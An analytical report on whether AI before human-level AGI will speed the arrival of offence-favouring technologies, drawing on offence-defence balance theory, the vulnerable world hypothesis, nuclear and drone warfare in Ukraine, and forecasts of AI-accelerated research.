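# Offence-favouring technologies before human-level AI: whether dangerous capabilities would arrive faster, and what that means for stability

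## The claim and the terms it uses

An offence-favouring technology is one whose spread makes successful attack easier relative to defence. Writers on catastrophic risk have worried about such technologies since the first atomic bombs, and some now connect the worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. They think AI well short of AGI will speed up research in fields such as biology and computer security, and that some of the results will help attackers more than defenders. Dangerous inventions would then arrive faster in the last years before AGI than they did in earlier periods.

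That view contains three claims:

1. Some offence-favouring technologies become usable before AGI exists.
2. New ones arrive faster as AI approaches human level.
3. The years before AGI therefore become less stable: catastrophe grows more likely in any given year, or states have more reason to attack each other.

These claims need not all be true together. Dangerous capabilities could appear before AGI at the same pace as in the twentieth century, with no contribution from AI. They could arrive faster and leave the world no less safe, if AI sped up vaccines and software patches as much as it sped up pathogens and break-ins. The period could also become dangerous even if nobody had a new weapon. A state might expect its rival to build a decisive system, meaning an AI that would give its controller (or the system itself) an advantage no rival could resist, and might attack while it still could.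 So the step marked by "therefore" in the claim about stability needs its own support.

### What attack and defence cost

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to achieve a given harm, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The Course Correct, a blog with an essay series on the subject, expresses it as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, so a value above 1 favours defence. Suppose a country wants half the territory of a mountainous neighbour. If the invasion would cost $3 billion and the neighbour could stop it for $1 billion, the balance is 3:1.

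Even with the same armies and weapons, the balance in this example varies widely with who attacks whom and how much the attacker wants to take. If the invader wants the whole country, the small population has to defend every valley and the ratio may fall to 1:1. Against a different neighbour with a long exposed coast, it might be 1:2. If the mountain country has built its army for attack and invades, the ratio might be 1:6.

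Two rivals who might each strike first have two balances, one for each direction of attack. Multiplying them gives a compound balance, here 3:1 times 1:6, or 1:2. The Course Correct treats a compound value below 1 as pushing both sides towards attack, but such a value guarantees only that attacking is cheaper than defending for at least one of them. That can still be enough to start a war. If *a* is a country's cost of attacking and *d* its cost of defending, the compound balance is (a₁/d₂) × (a₂/d₁), which equals (a₁/d₁) × (a₂/d₂). When this product is below 1, at least one of a₁/d₁ and a₂/d₂ must also be below 1.

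Whether AI favours offence or defence depends as much on the domain as on who the opponents are. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one AI system can favour offence in one domain and defence in another. They expect attackers to have a head start in many domains, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than covering all of them. That seems right, but they infer it from the nature of the two tasks and don't measure the costs of either.

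The level of investment can even change which side a technology favours. A piece of software has a limited number of flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. If both sides search a little more, the attacker may benefit. Once both can search almost exhaustively, the defender will have patched nearly every flaw. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, on whose work Corsi and colleagues build, call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If they are right, AI could help hackers now and still favour defenders once both sides have much more of it.

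No one can sort inventions into "defensive" and "offensive" once and for all, either. In another example from The Course Correct, a country builds impenetrable border walls against one rival. A second rival has highly transmissible pathogens but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove much of that fear.

### The years before AGI

The pre-AGI window is the period in which AI already speeds up dangerous capabilities but no AGI yet exists. It has no sharp end date, partly because people define AGI differently. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) defines AGI as a system that can rapidly learn to match an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen considers this close to OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically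 valuable work". Still, AI could meet the two definitions years apart, since one requires "nearly all" intellectual tasks and the other "most" economically valuable work.

The larger difficulty is that AI does not improve evenly. AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go far better than any human ever has, but it could do nothing else. Corsi and colleagues give the more worrying example of AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They see uses for it both in finding new treatments and in designing harmful biological agents. Similarly, an AI might find software flaws better than any human team but be unable to keep a laboratory project going for a week. It would not be AGI, so the window would still be open, but anyone defending a network against it would face superhuman skill at finding flaws. A capability could therefore be far above human level for years before AGI appeared.

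### Arrival, arrival rate, defence lag and spread

Cyberattack, engineered disease and submarine detection have little in common technically, so this report compares them using four general measures. Arrival is whether a capability is usable yet. The arrival rate is the number of new dangerous capabilities that become feasible per year. Each case includes only one arrival, so its evidence for this measure is how fast its own capability is improving. Defence lag is the time between a dangerous capability becoming usable and adequate defences being in place. Spread is the growth in the number of actors able to use the capability.

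The average number of undefended dangerous capabilities at any time is the arrival rate multiplied by the defence lag. If one new capability arrives each year and each stays undefended for three years, the average is three. If AI doubles the arrival rate and the lag stays the same, the average rises to six. If AI also halves the lag, the average returns to three.

Evidence that AI accelerates dangerous research does not by itself show that the world will be more dangerous or less stable, because the same AI may also shorten the lag before defences are in place. There is reason to expect AI to speed up defence less than it speeds up the research, since factories still have to make the vaccine and hospitals still have to install the patch, but how much less will vary by case. The effect on stability also depends on whether danger accrues for as long as people live with a technology, which Nick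 Bostrom calls state risk, or comes mainly from introducing it, which he calls transition risk.

### Early versions of the claim

The idea predates modern AI. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann attributed the crisis of his day to rapid technical progress and its probable further acceleration. Von Neumann saw no way to separate useful techniques from harmful ones.

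The best-known popular version of this worry comes from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need large facilities or rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. His concern was the spread of dangerous capabilities. He thought the number of people able to do enormous damage would rise sharply once information, rather than materials or facilities, was what limited them.

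In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a related $400 bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* quotes Rees as saying that he first wrote about such hazards in 2002, when some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe more likely than he did.

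Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people, but whether Rees had won the bet depended on the virus's origin, which was in dispute. An escape from a laboratory would count as an error, and a natural jump from animals would not. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, asked whether it was time to decide a winner. A commentator in The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) thought it already clear that Rees had won. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. UnHerd, writing after the deadline had passed, still described the bet as unsettled. The wager is weak evidence for the wider claim either way. Even if the virus did escape from a laboratory, trained professionals would have made the error, so we could infer little from it about whether mass destruction is coming within reach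 of small groups.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, offered a mock version of Moore's law in 2008: every eighteen months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. The quip has no data behind it, but it illustrates how a steady fall in difficulty can produce a steep rise in the number of capable people, because high scores are so rare. About one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160, and about one in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the threshold started at 160, it would fall to 145 in about twenty-two years, and the number of people above it would grow roughly fortyfold.

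### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most careful statement of the claim is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one, and Bostrom puts this down to luck. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce. He doubts that any ban or secrecy would have held for long if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

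Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that makes the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out forbidden acts, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too.

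Even if very few people would use a city-destroying weapon, attacks become likely once enough people can build one. If one person in a million would use it given the chance, there will probably be no attack when a thousand people can build one, but about a hundred attacks when a hundred million can. The damage from each attack matters just as much. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

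Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction that has become too easy. Type-2a covers destruction that powerful actors have an incentive to cause. One of his examples is technology for tracking missile submarines, which could make a nuclear first strike look safe. Type-2b is the sum of many small harms, like a much worse version of global warming, and Type-0 is an accident nobody foresaw. The claim about the pre-AGI years draws mostly on Types 1 and 2a. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when the dangerous method becomes known and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable, if it ever does. Defence lag is the time between the two.

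Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is only that a black ball will come out of the urn "at some point", with no date, order or rate specified. If every black ball came out centuries after AGI, the hypothesis would be true but the claim about the pre-AGI years would be false. If a dozen dark grey balls came out before AGI and no black ball ever did, the claim could well be true even though the hypothesis was false. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's argument, or his remedies of much stronger policing and global governance, without believing that the years just before AGI are especially dangerous.

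### Nielsen's criticisms

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts several parts of it. He argues that it is not testable in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies and nobody can search them all. Even a cheap invention that wiped everyone out would not show that such an outcome had been near-inevitable. Evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and Nielsen thinks that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should give people pause. He also observes that Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic condition mostly by what it lacks, and that terms such as "governance" might have no clear meaning for a civilisation of very different creatures. That second complaint seems minor for present purposes.

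His objection to the urn is stronger. A ball has its colour before anyone draws it, but how dangerous a technology is depends on what surrounds it. Fire is less dangerous in a town with flame-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws. In his later essay Nielsen adds that the danger of weaponised smallpox depends on how many people are immune, and that intercontinental missiles would have posed a different danger if an effective shield had come first. He finds the urn "misleading in several ways" and prefers to ask whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow cheaply to catastrophic effect. He concedes that his own phrase also makes danger sound intrinsic, and that the urn at least allows for degrees of danger.

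If Nielsen is right, and the examples are hard to dispute, then how dangerous a period is depends both on which dangerous inventions appear and on the order in which they and their countermeasures arrive. He allows for exceptions, "dominant" recipes for ruin that would be extremely difficult to defend against in any environment. For those, the defence lag never ends, and the only protection would be to keep anyone from finding the recipe.

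Nielsen also proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even with today's weak governance. He sees a continuum between the two hypotheses, and thinks many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly end without arguing for it. He expects that recipes for ruin will probably be found eventually if discovery continues under present institutions. He notes that dangerous weapons seldom appear by chance, and instead come from searches guided by better understanding. This is another way in which discovery differs from drawing balls blindly from an urn. It is also the most direct reason to think that AI could raise the arrival rate, since AI might be good at directing searches.

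Nielsen takes seriously the objection that intelligence may not be what holds science back. Much of science depends on facts that have to be observed, sometimes over long periods, so even vastly greater intelligence might help surprisingly little. He replies that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would remove many of today's bottlenecks, though new ones would replace them. But systems built before AGI are weaker than superintelligence by definition and would presumably remove fewer bottlenecks, so the claim that dangerous capabilities arrive faster before AGI needs evidence about how those weaker systems affect the pace of research.

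## Earlier weapons: nuclear arms, trench warfare and drones

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of an offence-favouring technology, and they went from laboratory discovery to use in war in under seven years. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, and in August 1957 it flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a weapon that can reach another continent in about half an hour. Wartime urgency and enormous spending drove the early part of this timeline, so a dangerous capability can arrive fast without AI.

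### Why deterrence took the place of defence

No reliable defence against nuclear missiles followed. The best-known attempt was the Strategic Defense Initiative, announced by President Reagan in 1983, which aimed to make the missiles obsolete by intercepting them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, uses it as an example of how hard it is to shift the balance between offence and defence on purpose, since an impermeable shield proved unfeasible despite heavy investment.

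Part of the reason is arithmetic. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model of missiles fired at a defended target. They have a warship in mind, but the same reasoning applies to cities. The attacker fires A missiles, and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting. The expected number of hits is then

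Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose interceptors work 90 per cent of the time and every surviving missile hits. If 100 missiles face 100 interceptors, ten get through. If 1,000 face 1,000, a hundred get through. To reduce that to ten, the defender needs 2,000 interceptors, so a tenfold increase in missiles requires a twentyfold increase in interceptors. Even then, ten nuclear warheads would still ruin ten cities. A real defender is probably worse off, because this model assumes that interceptors fail independently. If one kind of decoy fools all of them, firing more won't help much.

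States that could not stop a nuclear attack relied on deterrence, threatening to retaliate in kind. The threat worked only if enough of their own weapons would survive the attack, which is why missile submarines matter so much. For decades, attack cost less than defence, but an attacker could still expect to lose its own cities. This history counts against the view that offence-favouring weapons must make war more likely.

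Better defences can make such an arrangement less stable. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, an article on ballistic missile defence, argues that a credible shield looks to a rival like preparation to attack without fear of retaliation. The rival then builds more missiles, and the defender has to improve the shield. If the numbers above are roughly right, the rival will usually win that race unless interceptors are much cheaper than missiles.

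It is less clear how far this reassurance extends to other weapons. Deterrence needs an identifiable attacker with something to lose. The small groups that worried Joy and Bostrom might have no cities to lose and might never be identified. Nuclear weapons have also spread slowly, to nine states in just over eighty years, because the materials are so hard to make. Even for nuclear weapons, eighty years without a war is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long.

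### Tabarrok's case that the balance rarely changes

Nuclear weapons might be an exception. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that technological revolutions have seldom changed the offence-defence balance much, so anyone who expects AI to change it radically has the burden of proof. His main evidence is data on war deaths per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. In his reading, no later technology pushed the rate far outside its range between 1400 and 1650.

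Tabarrok finds similar stability in computer security. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but attackers have not taken over the internet. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than GDP, but he considers this in line with the combined growth of GDP and the share of it that is online. He adds that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

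His tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend too. An invader must hold what it has conquered, and hackers need to keep their own machines secure. If every actor needs both attack and defence, a technology that helps only attack or only defence may not change the distribution of power much.

Critics have pointed out that a series with no trend can still vary widely. The rate swings between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which for today's population of about eight billion would mean between 80,000 and 8 million deaths. Tabarrok's chart uses a logarithmic scale, which makes the swings look smaller. A tendency to return to the average does not help if one swing ends civilisation, and such a swing could not appear in any series of this kind because nobody would be left to compile it.

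One critic went further and argued that the worst wars had become deadlier since 1600. Another writer replied that a few extreme events cannot establish such a trend, and the critic moved significantly towards this view. The objection about fatal swings doesn't depend on whether the trend exists.

It's also doubtful that deaths per head measure the balance at all, since they may depend mostly on how many people a country will sacrifice before it gives up. In the First World War, defence was unusually strong, yet the death toll was enormous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a theoretical reason to expect this mismatch. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, war is likely when offence has a large advantage, but the wars tend to be short and small. Outcomes are worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where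 states have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war they fight is large. The same death rate could therefore occur under very different balances.

Other evidence suggests that the balance has moved a lot. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe note that most analysts before 1914 did not realise how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence. Years of trench warfare followed. On one common reading of later military history, tanks, aircraft and heavier firepower then made fixed lines untenable between rich, well-equipped armies, which had to hide and move to survive. That would be a reversal within a few decades, but Tabarrok's series does not show it, because deaths peaked in both world wars.

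Encryption, by contrast, has shifted greatly in favour of defenders. In the Second World War, elite teams could break an enemy's codes, whereas free software today provides encryption that probably no government can break directly. This gain would be hard to see in data on security spending, because people put more of value online when they could protect it, and spending rose with the amount they had to protect.

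The biological evidence has a different weakness. A terrorist group gains nothing when a price falls from a thousand times what it can afford to a hundred times, so most of the decline in sequencing costs could not have led to attacks, even if the technology favours offence.

Tabarrok's evidence does support the narrower claim that very large technological changes have happened without a lasting rise in the share of people who die in wars. Anyone forecasting that AI will be different therefore needs an argument specific to AI. But his explanation covers actors who have a lot to defend, so it is much less reassuring about a small group with no territory, or one that doesn't expect to survive its own attack.

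### Why more weapons on both sides can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that ground invasions follow the same offensive-then-defensive pattern as the search for software flaws. They think it is easier to predict the effect of adding more of an existing weapon than that of introducing a new one. A new weapon brings new tactics, which armies learn partly by trial and error, while the effects of greater numbers follow rules that a model can capture.

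In their model of a ground invasion, an attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. Only a limited number of soldiers can be useful at each point. Defenders have the advantage of cover, so the attacker must outnumber them at a point to break through there. The defender does best by spreading troops evenly across the points, and the attacker does best by filling as many points as possible to the limit.

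Take a front with ten points and a breakthrough ratio of 2:1, as Garfinkel and Dafoe do, and suppose that each point has room for 10,000 soldiers. The attacker then loses two soldiers for every defender at the points it attacks. If the two armies are always the same size, the model gives these results:

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
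| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies double from 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, the attacker gains, because it can attack a second point while the defenders are still thinly spread. At 50,000 each, every point has enough defenders to wear down the largest force that fits there, so no attack gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation.

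The *share* of attackers who get through falls with each row of the table, from 80 per cent to zero. Extra troops initially help the attacker only because the model measures success by the number of soldiers who get through. That seems the right measure for an invasion, since a force behind enemy lines needs a certain size to achieve anything, but it makes the early advantage depend partly on how one defines success.

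The pattern should appear elsewhere if a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, and the attacker can exploit gaps until then. Software flaws meet these conditions. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds a random half, the attacker has about 25 that the defender missed. If each side finds 90, the attacker has only about nine. Missile defence probably doesn't meet them, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they could block every path to the target.

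Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest that France's defence in 1940 might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it.

AI matters here because it can cheaply multiply quantities such as the number of flaws each side finds and the number of drones each side flies. The model is hard to use for forecasting because it doesn't show where on the curve we are. Unless someone can estimate where the turning point lies, "attackers first, defenders later" is compatible with almost any result in a given year. The simple version also assumes equal growth on both sides, which is rare in a real war.

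Garfinkel and Dafoe expected growing drone swarms to help attackers at first. They thought defenders might eventually catch up by filling the airspace with their own drones, because drones can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn. They called this "plausible but far from certain".

### Drones on the front line in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best current test of that expectation, though an imperfect one. Human pilots fly many of the drones individually, so these are not the coordinated swarms that Garfinkel and Dafoe discussed. The figures below also don't separate AI's contribution from that of cheap motors and cameras. They are evidence about whether a cheap, fast-improving weapon favours attack, but much weaker evidence about whether AI makes such weapons arrive sooner.

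On the ground, drones seem mostly to have helped the defender. Russia took 1,874 square miles of Ukraine in 2025 but only 46 in the first ten months of 2026, according to Institute for the Study of War (ISW) figures in Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026). Its net gain in November 2026 was just under 20 square kilometres, or about 8 square miles (Arab News, *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*), compared with 701 square kilometres in November 2025 (HotNews.ro, *Rusia a ocupat luna trecută cea mai mare suprafață din Ucraina*).

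Even Russia's earlier advance in Ukraine was slow. Particle News' *New CSIS report finds Russia's Ukraine advance crawling*, which summarises work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts it at 15 to 70 metres a day on the major fronts, compared with roughly 80 metres a day at the Somme in 1916.

Drones can produce this result even though they are weapons of attack. Soldiers have to move to advance, and drones detect movement. The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) describes a "kill zone" that reaches 20 kilometres, in which a drone can destroy a far more expensive tank. Russia has largely stopped using tanks for assaults. According to Ukraine's General Staff, drones caused about 70 per cent of Russian deaths and severe injuries in September 2026.

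Ukraine's drone forces spend little per casualty, if the country's own accounts are right. Their commander put the cost at $1,050 for autumn 2026 and $859 for November, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026).

Ukraine's figures for Russian losses need some care because Ukraine is a party to the war. Kyiv claims that 68,104 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in November, which Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) gives as 3,424 for each square kilometre gained. The ratio is so high partly because it uses Russia's net gain. Russian troops took or infiltrated about 232 square kilometres, while Ukrainian troops cleared about 214. Losses per square kilometre entered would be closer to 290.

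Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) reports that a NATO official put the losses at about 455,000 for 2026, more than the roughly 415,000 soldiers Russia had recruited. This gives some outside support for the scale of the losses, though NATO's estimate may not be independent of Ukraine's.

Both armies already had plenty of drones in 2025, so the presence of drones alone can't explain why the front moved so much less a year later. But Ukraine ordered about four times as many drones in 2026, as Mediafax reported in *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026), and it began hitting supply routes well behind the front. In the Hindustan Times article, ISW analyst George Barros attributes the slowdown mostly to these mid-range strikes. Before them, Russia could drive supplies to within about 20 miles of the line with little fear of attack. The larger numbers of drones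 would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's account of saturation, but their effect is hard to isolate because the new strikes and Russia's shortage of recruits came in the same year.

Drones can also help an army attack. In Operation Vivaldi, which began in earnest in September 2026, Ukraine first used mid-range drones to wear down Russian supplies around the town of Lyman. It then struck Russian drone pilots as its infantry and armour advanced. A Ukrainian commander said that his troops retook 107 square miles by mid-October, more than twice Russia's net gain in ten months. Hindustan Times notes that the corps involved was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources, so other units may not be able to do the same. Still, the advantage may pass to an attacker that can first disable the defender's drones.

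Defences against front-line drones have improved as well. Ukraine claimed to have stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Russian Molniya and Lancet drones, or about 91 per cent, in one week from late October 2026. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) prices a basic Molniya at about $1,500 and a Lancet at up to $68,000. We can't tell which side spent more without knowing what Ukraine used to stop the drones.

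### The contest over Ukraine's cities

Long-range drones have given the attacker more of an advantage. Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2022, and stopping them was at first far more expensive than launching them. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) puts the price of a Shahed at as little as $35,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor missile at over $3 million, about 85 times as much. Using a Patriot could still make sense to save a power station, but no country could afford to do it thousands of times a month.

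Ukraine responded with small drones that chase and destroy other drones and cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. In February 2026 these interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and brought down more than 1,500 Russian drones. If every sortie had used up an interceptor, each kill would have cost at most about $13,000 to $21,000, well below the price of a Shahed. This estimate leaves out radars and crews, and some of the targets were probably cheaper than Shaheds, so the true margin is smaller. Even so, the interceptors had made defence much cheaper relative to attack.

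Defence lagged by around three years in this case. Ukraine stopped many Shaheds with guns and missiles from the start, but it began buying interceptor drones in bulk only in 2025. Interception rates peaked at around 95 per cent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), although Russian launches had grown from about 400 a month before mid-2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026.

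Russia then made its drones faster. It launched about 450 of the faster type in June 2026 and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. An ordinary Shahed flies at under 200 kilometres an hour. Many of the interceptors Ukraine tested in July were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour.

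In October, Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds but only 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones, as UA.News reported in *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). By the last week of November, the rate for jet drones had risen to 77.4 per cent, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. When the interception rate falls from 95 to 77 per cent, more than four times as many drones get through for each hundred launched.

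Ukraine has partly caught up in about five months, but at a higher price. Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026) reports that one new jet-powered interceptor is supposed to cost less than $10,000. If each kill takes two, the interceptors would cost up to $20,000 per kill, not counting radar, crews and training.

Cheap drones have helped defenders in some ways and attackers in others. They have made it harder to take ground, except where an attacker could suppress the defender's drones first, but they have also let Russia keep striking cities at a price it can sustain. In the air, the advantage has shifted more than once as each side adapted. That resembles Tabarrok's picture of a balance that keeps returning towards the middle, though people in Kyiv have to endure the attacks in the meantime.

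Drones and the interceptors used against them are now spreading to other wars. The Kyiv Independent reports that Iranian drones in the Persian Gulf got past sophisticated American air defences and caused billions of dollars in damage, and that Ukrainian specialists took their interceptors there to help protect US bases.

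## The forecast of a century of technical progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the fullest argument that AI will speed up invention in general. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years, unless the world agrees to slow down. If so, dangerous inventions that would otherwise have been spread over a century could arrive within the same decade.

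Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, which they measure as the number of human researchers who could contribute as much, could grow about 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025. That figure multiplies two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. While AI contributes very little research, even growth this fast hardly changes the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, a point they call parity, total effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI effort.

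### From research effort to progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert effort into progress with a standard formula from growth economics:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

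Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ, the parameter for this effect, at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. People also tend to find the easiest ideas first, an effect known as fishing out. With β, the parameter for fishing out, at 2.4, keeping up the same percentage growth takes about nine times as many researchers each time the technology level doubles.

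If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, the formula gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. A century of progress in a decade therefore means growth of about 12.5 per cent a year for ten years. To raise the rate tenfold at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year to make up for fishing out, a further 29-fold rise over the decade. Multiplying the two gives about 620, hence their claim that a century in a decade requires a 600-fold rise in effort. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, they find that it has to roughly double every year, a rise of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

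MacAskill and Moorhouse then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting bigger by the time parity arrives. In the aggressive scenario, parity arrives soon, with plenty of room left to scale up. This scenario also includes a software feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI, without needing more chips. They think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would accelerate AI progress.

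| Growth in the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

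(A later passage in the paper puts the conservative total at ten billion, but five-fold growth for ten years comes to about ten million.)

Even the conservative scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of about 10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this scenario would multiply the technology level by about 50, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The same formula gives only about twice as many years for the aggressive scenario, because diminishing returns offset most of the extra effort.

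These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The exponents come from economists' work on the period from 1930 to 2015, and research effort grew only about twentyfold over roughly that time. The conservative scenario applies them to an increase half a million times larger, and nobody knows whether they would still hold.

### Experiments and equipment

Nielsen took seriously the objection that intelligence may not be what holds science back, and it applies here too. Some experiments have to happen one after another, and drug trials have to wait for the human body to respond. Laboratories and pilot plants are expensive, and if they don't expand along with AI effort, each additional AI researcher will be less useful than the last.

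MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and they modify the formula to estimate by how much. They give cognitive work a weight of 0.7 and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If physical work and equipment don't grow, the required rise in cognitive effort goes from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold (calculated here from their numbers). They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below the increase in the conservative scenario.

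They also give several reasons to expect the physical limits to loosen. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. Companies would have strong incentives to build more laboratories, and robots could eventually staff them. Progress in mathematics and computer science could keep the average rate of progress high even if medicine did not advance.

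The modified formula, though, makes the disputed assumption that enough thinking can make up for a fixed number of laboratories. In a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell with the idea, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher version, in which AI does the easily divided tasks first and is left with work that has to wait for experiments. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. In this version, a ten-million-fold increase in effort brings growth to 19.6 per cent a year, above the 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up. But they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once fishing out is added back.

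It looks weaker still over the whole decade, since growth reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end. If effort rises five-fold each year, growth averages about 10.6 per cent, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress, before any allowance for fishing out. That would still be an extraordinary acceleration. But the calculation shows that the forecast depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, and we can't settle this with data from the twentieth century.

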